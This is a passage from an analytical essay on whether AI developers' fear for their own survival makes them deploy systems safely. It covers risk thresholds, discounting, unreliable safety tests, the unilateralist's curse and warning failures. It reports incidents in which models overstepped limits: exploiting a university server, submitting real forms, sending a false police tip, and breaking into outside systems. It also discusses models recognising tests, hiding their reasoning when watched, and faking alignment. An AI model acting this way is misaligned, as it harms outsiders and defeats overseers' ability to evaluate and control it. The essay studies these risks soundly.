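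Because a developer and society accept different levels of risk, making an AI system safer can leave society worse off. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the *dangerous valley* problem. Even a selfish developer is afraid to release a very unsafe system, and may have little use for it anyway, so the system stays in the laboratory. Society can welcome the release of a very safe system. But making a very unsafe system somewhat safer can move it into the range between the two, where the developer is willing to deploy it while it is still too dangerous for everyone else.

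In the invented case, the valley runs from a risk of 1 per cent to a risk of 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, the company would expect to lose $30 billion, so it does not deploy the system. If researchers cut the risk to 6 per cent, the company's expected loss falls to $12 billion and it deploys. Society then faces an expected harm of $120 billion, where before it faced no danger from this system. If the researchers had cut the risk below 1 per cent, society as well as the company would have gained.

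Binder's risk compensation effect is similar, except that the selfish actor deploys early because it fears other dangers that humanity would survive. The dangerous valley exists because outsiders bear most of the harm. If the company were worth $2 trillion and courts could take all of it, both thresholds would be 1 per cent and the valley would disappear.

Guest and colleagues add that a developer who misjudges the risk can enter the valley without knowing it. The problem can also arise when a developer decides whether to start or continue training, since a capable enough model might be dangerous before anyone releases it. Regulators, or researchers whose disapproval would embarrass a company, might also object to a very unsafe system but tolerate a moderately unsafe one.

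One remedy is licensing, which would let a government block deployments that pose more risk than society will accept. Governments don't always judge such risks well, but Guest and colleagues expect a government to gain less than the developer from any particular release. They also suggest a windfall clause, because a developer that must share extreme profits has less reason to gamble for them. If the company in the invented case had to give away 90 per cent of its $20 billion gain, it would keep $2 billion, and its threshold would fall from 10 per cent to society's 1 per cent. A real windfall clause would apply only to profits above a very high level, so it might not cover a gain of this size.

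Governments could also limit how many organisations can enter the valley by restricting access to the largest computing clusters and helping developers protect their models from theft. Such limits could concentrate power in a few hands.

Guest and colleagues consider alignment research extremely valuable, but they think it matters who pays for which kind. Companies will fund alignment work that makes their products more useful, because customers pay for the improvement. Governments and charities can add more by funding work whose main benefit is a lower risk of large accidents or misuse.

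### When the loss comes late

Delay further reduces the weight a developer gives to its own share of the harm. A company that discounts future money at 7 per cent a year treats a loss 20 years away as about a quarter of its size, because a quarter of the sum, invested today at 7 per cent, would grow to about the full amount by then. If the $200 billion loss in the invented case would come in 20 years, the company counts it as about $52 billion today. A 5 per cent chance of that loss then counts as $2.6 billion, against an immediate gain of $20 billion.

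| When the disaster would happen | What a $200 billion loss counts as today | Highest risk the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $200 billion | 10% |
| In 10 years | $102 billion | 20% |
| In 20 years | $52 billion | 39% |
| In 35 years | $19 billion | 100% |

If the harm were delayed by 35 years, the company would deploy a system certain to destroy it. Investors apply such discount rates to ordinary projects because money now is worth more than money later. The same arithmetic makes little sense for deaths, but a company that considers only its finances would use it anyway.

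The people who made the decision may also have retired, sold their shares or died before the disaster. Carlsmith points out that even an executive who expected a system to eventually seek power could profit from it in the meantime.

Markets can give people a reason to care about what happens to an asset after they sell it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, gives the example of a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. He has reason to repair it even if he plans to sell the house this year, because the repair will raise the price. By the same logic, an executive about to sell his shares should worry about a disaster 20 years away if investors expect it and pay less for the shares today.

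Investors can't easily check how dangerous advanced AI is, and they disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. Those who think it might end the world have little reason to trade on that belief, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Even when investors see the danger, a developer's share price reflects only what the company could lose, which leaves out most of the harm to outsiders.

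### The comparison with climate change

Carlsmith thought a severe AI failure might differ from carbon emissions because it could hurt the decision-makers badly and at once, but he also explained why this may not be enough to make them careful. As with emissions, a single decision to deploy may hardly raise the risk of a severe disaster, because the system might be unlikely to misbehave or able to do only limited damage. These small risks add up over time and across many developers. Many uncoordinated systems could also together cause a catastrophe that no single system or deployment would have caused alone.

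Suppose each deployment carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A developer that accepts risks below 1 per cent will go ahead each time without much worry. Yet the chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent over 100 deployments and about 63 per cent over 1,000. Every developer might have refused a 63 per cent risk, but they only ever decided on one deployment at a time. In practice, later deployments might be safer because developers have learned from earlier ones, or more dangerous because the systems have become more capable.

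*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* explains why some kinds of pollution are easier to deal with than others. If a bakery's noise bothers the neighbours, the baker can offer them free bread, or people who mind noise less can move in. A bakery that pollutes a whole city's air has too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can measure the pollution and regulate it. Controlling global pollution requires countries to agree, and if the damage comes late, politicians have little to gain by acting now. The risk from AI combines all of these difficulties, and people also disagree about whether the danger exists.

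A commenter on the essay pointed out that neighbours can strike a deal with the baker only if the law protects their property and the talks don't cost too much. An AI takeover could destroy the governments that enforce property rights, so the people at risk can't rely on compensation afterwards.

A second difference from climate change favours caution. Billions of people emit carbon, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so one company's decision can matter more. The essay argues that an AI researcher who resigns achieves little, since the company will hire someone nearly as good. Another commenter accepted this for employees but doubted that it applied to a chief executive, who controls how the company spends its resources. If he expects superintelligence soon, thinks it dangerous and wants to live, it is less clear that his best move is to keep building.

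### Losing influence slowly

Some writers think people could lose control of AI without any company noticing an accident of its own. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we can't. A police department could use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing more crime. An investor's wealth could grow on paper while he had less and less control over how it was used. As more of society runs on such measures, people gradually lose the ability to steer it. Christiano expects many well-informed observers to be unsure whether things are getting better or worse.

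He also describes a more sudden ending, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more. During a crisis such as a war, many of them might stop cooperating at about the same time. By then society might depend on them too much to switch them off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do most of this more cheaply, that need disappears. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with machines depends less on its citizens' goodwill. The companies can then use their wealth to shape laws that speed up the replacement of people. Businesses that keep humans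 in charge may lose customers to competitors that don't.

The developer is among those who gain at each step, because it sells the systems that replace people. Kulveit and colleagues think nearly everyone could eventually lose influence, and that this might lead to human extinction. The developer's owners would then share everyone else's fate, but they would probably be among the last to feel it. Their position resembles Bob's in Grace's story, where he bought a system that served his business and left the loss of control to later generations.

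The process might not go that far. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where society was heading and use their help to change course. Voters could also act while their votes still mattered. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that aligning AI with individual users doesn't guarantee that those users can act together, and that people may find it hardest to change course just when their influence is shrinking. The disagreement is partly about how well people would coordinate if they had better advice, and current evidence can't settle that. A selfish developer has little reason to investigate, since the early stages are profitable.

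### When outsiders are hurt first

Carlsmith's comparison with a doomsday virus relies on the idea that people who handle a deadly pathogen have every reason to contain it. Pathogens probably escaped from laboratories with this incentive in two accidents in the late 1970s, and the known victims were mostly or entirely outsiders.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died, though the count may be incomplete because the KGB had confiscated hospital records. Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock died in villages farther along the same line. Soviet officials attributed the outbreak to contaminated meat,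 and the laboratory avoided much of the blame while the secret lasted. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory run by Henry Bedson. The laboratory staff were up to date with their vaccinations, but Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966. She died in September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct, though the route remains disputed. A court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

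The inquiry also found that Bedson had increased his work with the virus to finish before the laboratory closed, while telling the World Health Organization that the work was declining. The accident did harm Bedson, who headed the laboratory, but not through infection. He took his own life while in quarantine.

The staff in Birmingham worked closest to the virus, and a vaccine protected them. An AI laboratory may also be able to protect itself better than outsiders can protect themselves, because it knows which systems it is testing and can keep its own network separate from them. These advantages would not help much against a superintelligent system, but they could matter a lot in smaller accidents.

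Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several minor incidents of this kind, in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company knows of no case involving its customers' data or its own internal systems.

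In one case, a model called Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and exploited it to run commands there and finish its calculations. In another, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it lost access to a practice copy. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped.

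In the best-known case, which involved the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out on 18 July. One page was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was inventing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Claude has dangerous aims, but it shows how a developer's test can affect people who never agreed to take part.

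A false tip that Claude submitted about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, and they called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have wasted time on it and the victim's family might have had false hope, with almost no direct harm to Anthropic.

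After Anthropic found the incidents, it briefed the White House, faced public criticism and dropped some public evaluations. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It accepted these burdens even though the direct harm had fallen on others, which suggests that reputation, fear of regulation or concern for outsiders can make a developer careful in some cases where self-preservation does not. But reputation and regulation can restrain a developer only if the harm becomes known, and in Philadelphia that depended on Anthropic's own search and disclosure.

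More serious incidents also affected outsiders first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped with the tests.

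Courts may make developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over an incident last summer in which an OpenAI agent allegedly entered the computer systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI calls the incident serious but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH. Philadelphia's city government plans to explore new regulation with state and federal officials.

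## Failures the developer cannot see

A developer that would die in a catastrophe has no selfish reason to hold back if it believes no catastrophe is coming. Premise 4 of the shared-fate argument is that the developer can recognise the danger in time. If that is false, the developer may deploy a misaligned system even if the other three premises are true.

Suppose a developer refuses to accept more than a 10 per cent risk of its own destruction. Its newest system carries a 20 per cent risk, but after months of testing the developer estimates 3 per cent, so it deploys the system. The developer was not reckless by its own standards, but its estimate was wrong. The opposite mistake, holding back a safe system because it looks dangerous, wastes time and money, but the developer can correct it later with more tests.

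### What shapes the developer's belief

Carlsmith lists five things that affect how accurately decision-makers judge whether a system is aligned:

- how much effort they put into gathering evidence, and how good their tools are
- how well they can predict and control the situations the system will meet after deployment, and how closely those resemble its training and tests
- whether the system deceives or manipulates the people testing it
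- how much experience they have had with alignment problems, and how prominent such problems are in their field
- how well they reason in general

Fear for its own safety can make a developer spend more on tests, or release a system to a few customers first. It can't give the developer experience of failures that haven't happened yet, and it may not improve the reasoning of leaders who want to believe that their system is safe. A developer that is already confident in its system also sees little point in paying for another year of tests, even though the tests are supposed to check whether that confidence is justified.

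Developers can miss faults even when nothing is hiding them. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the fault earlier. These filters guard against misuse, so the lapse reveals nothing about the models' aims. But an ordinary fault in the company's own software lasted eleven months, and a misaligned system might make its faults harder to find by actively concealing them.

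In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify AI disasters by what the builders knew and wanted. They focus on *prepotent* AI, meaning AI that would transform the world in ways people could not stop. In one type of disaster, no single team is responsible for building the system. In the others, a team fails to recognise that the system is so powerful, fails to recognise that it is misaligned, loses control of its release, or releases it deliberately.

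Self-interest gives a developer good reason not to deliberately release a misaligned system, but it protects much less against what Critch and Krueger call *unrecognised misalignment*. In their example, a team knows that its system is extremely powerful and plans to use it for some large and permanent benefit, but overestimates how well aligned it is. The system may even have deceived the team about its alignment. It may also become misaligned only after deployment, even though the team judged it correctly at first.

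A team that underestimates its system's power is more likely to miss a failure, because it will have designed its safety measures for something weaker. In an example from Critch and Krueger, Group A deploys a system that lacks one key mental ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to acquire that ability. Both groups could have tested their own work carefully without discovering what the system would do with the algorithm.

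### What a passed test proves

A safety test's usefulness to the developer depends on how often misaligned systems pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 systems a company trains are misaligned, and that 95 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass the test. Then 76 of the 80 aligned systems pass, along with 2 of the 20 misaligned ones. About 2.6 per cent of the systems that pass are misaligned, compared with 20 per cent of all the systems trained.

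Now suppose that misaligned systems behave well during tests, so they too pass 95 per cent of the time. Of every 100 systems, 95 pass, and 19 of those are misaligned. The risk after a pass is still 20 per cent, so the company has learned nothing from the test about whether the system is misaligned.

| Share of misaligned systems that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|
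| 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 20.8% | 0% |

In the bottom row, a pass is slightly bad news, because aligned systems sometimes fail by accident and misaligned ones never do.

The company can't tell from its results that the test is worthless. It would see 95 of its 100 systems pass both if misaligned systems were fooling the test and if every system were aligned. It needs other evidence, which it could get by looking inside the systems or by trying the test on a system it deliberately made misaligned.

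A developer that deploys only if it puts the risk below 10 per cent is worse off trusting a worthless test than having no test. With no test, it would put the risk at 20 per cent and hold back. If it wrongly believes the test is good, a pass lowers its estimate to 2.6 per cent and it deploys. If a more sceptical developer thought it more than about 38 per cent likely that misaligned systems can fool the test, a pass would not bring its estimate below 10 per cent.

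More tests help only if they fail in different ways. A second, independent test as good as the first would cut the risk after two passes to about 0.3 per cent. But a system that can recognise one test may well recognise the next, and ten passes would then reduce the risk little more than one pass does.

The risk also depends on what the company does with the systems that fail. In the first case, 18 misaligned systems fail. If the company scraps every system that fails, the risk among those it keeps is 2.6 per cent. Suppose it instead retrains them until they pass, and that this corrects the aims of half the 18 but only teaches the other half to pass. All 100 systems now pass, and 11 of them are misaligned. This could happen because, according to Carlsmith, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers would detect.

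### Systems that recognise tests

A system doesn't need intelligence or intent to behave differently under test. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying evolution in simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test.

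Language models can recognise tests too. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave leading models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use. The best models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to recognise tests, and that this has made testing before release less reliable.

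Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour, and therefore what the test measures. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that models were less likely to take covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside one of its models that were associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

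These findings make the top row of the table harder to justify. The true pass rate for misaligned systems lies somewhere further down, though nobody knows where. The findings don't show that the models have dangerous aims, because a model may treat an artificial scenario as an exercise and answer accordingly, and a well-aligned model might also be more careful when it notices a test.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by reading a model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes mentions that the situation looks like a test. Many people worry that this kind of monitoring could stop working within a year or two, but Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate of four to five years in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025. He also said that researchers once wanted to train models on more writing about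 alignment so that the models could help with the research. Opinion has since reversed, partly because a misaligned model that knew the planned safeguards in detail could evade them more easily.

A good test result can mislead even when the system isn't deceiving anyone, because the system may behave well in every situation its developer tries and badly in one that nobody thought of. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, who design vaccines in a laboratory in return for food and entertainment. They may cooperate sincerely at first. But as people use them for more purposes around the world, the chimpanzees come across chances to get more food and entertainment by seizing power. People could not have observed in the laboratory how the chimpanzees would respond, because they never had such a chance there.

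### Several developers and one mistake

When several developers can each deploy a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to deploy it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even among developers who all mean well and are equally cautious, as long as any one of them can act alone.

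Suppose that five developers each have a system with a true risk of 20 per cent, and that each will deploy if its own estimate is below 10 per cent. The estimates are independent and correct on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 10 and 30 per cent. Each developer has about a 16 per cent chance of an estimate low enough to deploy. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one deploys is about 58 per cent.

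| Who decides | Chance of a deployment |
|---|---|
| One developer | 16% |
| Five developers, each for itself | 58% |
| Ten developers, each for itself | 82% |
| Five developers, by majority vote | 3% |
| Five developers, using the average of their estimates | 1% |

In this example, a developer that deploys has estimated the risk at about 5 per cent on average. It believes it is being careful, and it fears death as much as the four that held back. Since every developer has the same threshold, the extra danger comes entirely from errors in their estimates. Carlsmith adds that real developers also differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much they hope to gain, which makes it even more likely that one will deploy.

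The two bottom rows correspond to the remedy that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose, that each member of the group give weight to what the others think. A developer that alone believes a system is safe should suspect that it has made the largest error. This is hard for a company that believes it understands safety better than its rivals do. The original "unilateralist's curse" doesn't require anyone to hurry, but Tan uses the term for a developer that rushes to deploy first because it trusts its own safeguards more than anyone else's.

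Comparing estimates helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake. AI companies use similar training methods and tests. If a new kind of system passed all of those tests despite being misaligned, all five estimates would be too low, and both the vote and the average would favour deploying.

### Shah's reply

Shah argues that dangerous failures will show up early, in forms that people can survive and learn from. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that he could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and that he would be very surprised if this happened before anyone had caught an AI deceiving people in a less harmful case. The interviewers suggested that researchers might mistake the deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah thought that researchers would notice that a system had withheld information and would investigate why. He granted that they might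 be unable to tell whether it was deliberate, and that he had no particular argument to rule this out.

The first part of his prediction has held up fairly well. Researchers have caught models lying and scheming in experiments, long before any of them could threaten human survival. In the December 2025 interview, Shah said that most of these examples do not much resemble a capable AI pursuing an ambitious aim of its own. In one well-known experiment at Anthropic, a model tried to stop its trainers from changing its values, but it had arguably been trained to preserve them. This makes the examples less frightening, but also less useful as warnings about the worse kind of failure.

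Shah was also optimistic because companies were then training models on tasks lasting a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than form the long-range goals that would make seizing power useful. He also expected abilities to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, so that no single model would be unexpectedly powerful. He was less confident about behaviour, because a model's tendency to misbehave depends on details of the last stage of training and can change a lot from one version to the next. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will behave well because the last one did. Shah said that if a developer's case for safety depends on good behaviour, it has to test for this before release. Those tests again face the problem that a model may recognise it is being tested.

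His fallback doesn't require the developer to know whether a system is misaligned. He expects Google DeepMind to argue in the medium term that Gemini, its main model, is safe from misalignment because of *control*, meaning monitoring and restrictions designed to prevent harm even if the model has bad aims. This is the best answer to unseen misalignment, because the developer can assume the model is misaligned and only has to judge whether the safeguards would hold. The developer can still misjudge the safeguards, especially once a model is better than its developer at finding gaps in them.

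Carlsmith doubts that early failures will give developers enough warning. He uses the term "warning shots" for what this report calls *warning failures*, which are small enough to survive and clear enough to reveal a larger danger. He agrees that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. But as systems improve, they can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so warning failures may become rarer whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. Developers could then conclude that their repairs had worked, or that earlier systems had failed because they were less intelligent.

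Even when developers see a failure, they may fix only the symptom because that is easier. Shah, describing his own company, says a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and changing the model to improve one can unexpectedly disrupt others. Filters outside the model are much easier to update and can block a harmful answer within days, but they don't change the model's aims.

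Carlsmith acknowledges that the historical record is mixed. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, perhaps too few, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were moving towards a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and emissions continued. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its cause than climate damage, though it need not be.

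### What a warning failure has to show

Tan is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about warning failures. His examples are an AI trading program that causes a worldwide financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and terrorists who use freely available models to make a pathogen. Because of the cancellation effect, he expects even these to leave a race unchanged unless they change the payoffs.

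But a warning failure can also change the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and that probability doesn't cancel completely. In the earlier invented race, the prize was worth 100 and the system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, so going first was worth 80 more than letting the rival go first. If a failure persuaded both developers that the chance was only 50 per cent, the advantage would fall to 50. They would still race, because deploying cost them nothing. If deploying cost 60, the same news would reduce the advantage from 20 to minus 10, and both would prefer to wait. So by Tan's own formula, bad news about safety can stop a race when deployment is expensive and the prize is not too large.

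A failure can change a developer's decision only if a misaligned system is much more likely to produce it than an aligned system that made a mistake. Suppose a developer puts the risk of misalignment at 3 per cent and will deploy if it is below 10 per cent. A failure that is twice as likely from a misaligned system raises the estimate to only about 6 per cent, so the developer still deploys. The failure would have to be at least 3.6 times as likely to change the decision, or more than 110 times as likely if the developer's initial estimate were 0.1 per cent. The developers who are least worried about misalignment therefore need the strongest evidence to change their minds, and they are also the most likely to deploy.

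Anthropic took more than two months to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. That tip would hardly persuade either of them, because a model with no bad aims could easily have sent it. They would find it far more persuasive if a model copied itself to outside computers and then lied about it when questioned.

The developer must also learn something about its own systems from the failure. If a rival's model causes the disaster, a company can blame the rival's carelessness. Tan points out that this could speed up the race, since a developer that trusts its own safeguards has a stronger reason to win it. A failure would be harder to dismiss if it were traced to a training method that every company uses, or if it came back after its developer had announced a fix.

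A clear public failure could also reduce the unilateralist's curse by bringing the developers' estimates closer together. In the example with five developers, reducing the standard deviation of their estimates from 10 points to 5 would cut the chance that at least one deploys from 58 to 11 per cent.

The events of 2026 partly support both Shah and Tan. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The incidents changed what several competitors would say publicly, more than Tan's model would suggest. But the White House Accord that the companies signed later that month put no limit on their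 speed.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

Failures that serve as warnings are useful only if developers have time to respond before much more capable systems arrive. In November 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's time to respond was shrinking, and that the company had understated the change in its public account.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up of more than two was still plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have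 told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's, so this is not a simple case of a developer failing to see a danger. People outside the company had the poorer information. But there was also a disagreement about what the evidence meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

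Having all the data did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it. Some of the evidence was also weak. In a survey reported by The Indian Express, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) had warned that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers, and that Anthropic, in its argument, had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

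Outside experts had made the same kind of mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks people should have believed what the companies were already saying.

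How well outsiders can correct a developer's beliefs depends on what the developer lets them see. For the November assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and could interview staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could check its reasoning but not the data behind it. In the section they reviewed, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

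Competition also limits how much developers can learn from each other. Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but developers can't properly pool their estimates if each has to hide its evidence.

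METR's central finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if researchers need a year to understand a failure that serves as a warning and fix its cause, the models will advance in that year as much as they used to in two years. Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up other AI research, which would let the fixes keep pace, but he doubts governments will speed up in the same way.

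## How developers who saw the danger have behaved

Developers who fear death may still deploy a dangerous system if they misjudge it. But the leaders of the largest AI companies have said for years that AI might cause a global catastrophe, and they are still building it. If the strong form of the shared-fate argument were right, people who believe this would stop. The weaker form implies only that they would take more care than if the harm fell on strangers. That is harder to check, because developers also worry about their reputation, the law and their customers, and any of these worries could make them just as careful.

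### What company leaders have said

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Rendall and colleagues cite the statement as a reason to take the danger seriously. But it gives no probability, so people whose estimates of the risk ranged from one in a thousand to one in three could all sign it. It also doesn't separate misalignment from misuse.

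Later that year, on Logan Bartlett's podcast, Amodei put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote this estimate in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they cut his explanation of what it covers. It includes failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might set off, so it is not his estimate of the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, or of his own chance of dying in one.

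Even if it were, a selfish person might go ahead. By the threshold formula used earlier, he would accept a 10 per cent risk of death if success made the rest of his life at least 11 per cent better, and a 25 per cent risk if the improvement were at least 33 per cent.

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months, and he set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In June 2025 he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A few weeks later, at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". If he meant it, his curiosity outweighs his fear and premise 2 is false for him, though an offhand remark is weak evidence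 of what someone wants.

Some of these leaders knew about the danger before their money or careers gave them a reason to ignore it. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg guessed in written answers for the forum LessWrong that the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that nobody had a good estimate. These cases count against the strong form of the argument, because both men named the danger and chose to work on the technology anyway.

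### What OpenAI did when its tests went badly

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. It stopped training the model for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. OpenAI did this alone, and days before it announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

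A developer that feared for its own safety would halt training, because a system that escapes from the laboratory can endanger the staff before any customer has used it. But other motives could also explain a halt. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers in July, and a second break-in would have brought more lawsuits and bad press while OpenAI was preparing to go public. California also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. That law probably mattered least, since its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of two weeks without training.

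OpenAI's next decision, to release Astra, fits the argument less well. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the release in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it, at first to a limited group of users. A developer guided mainly by fear for its own survival would presumably have treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

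Rodriguez also points to a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Still, the clause makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on the least careful of its serious rivals.

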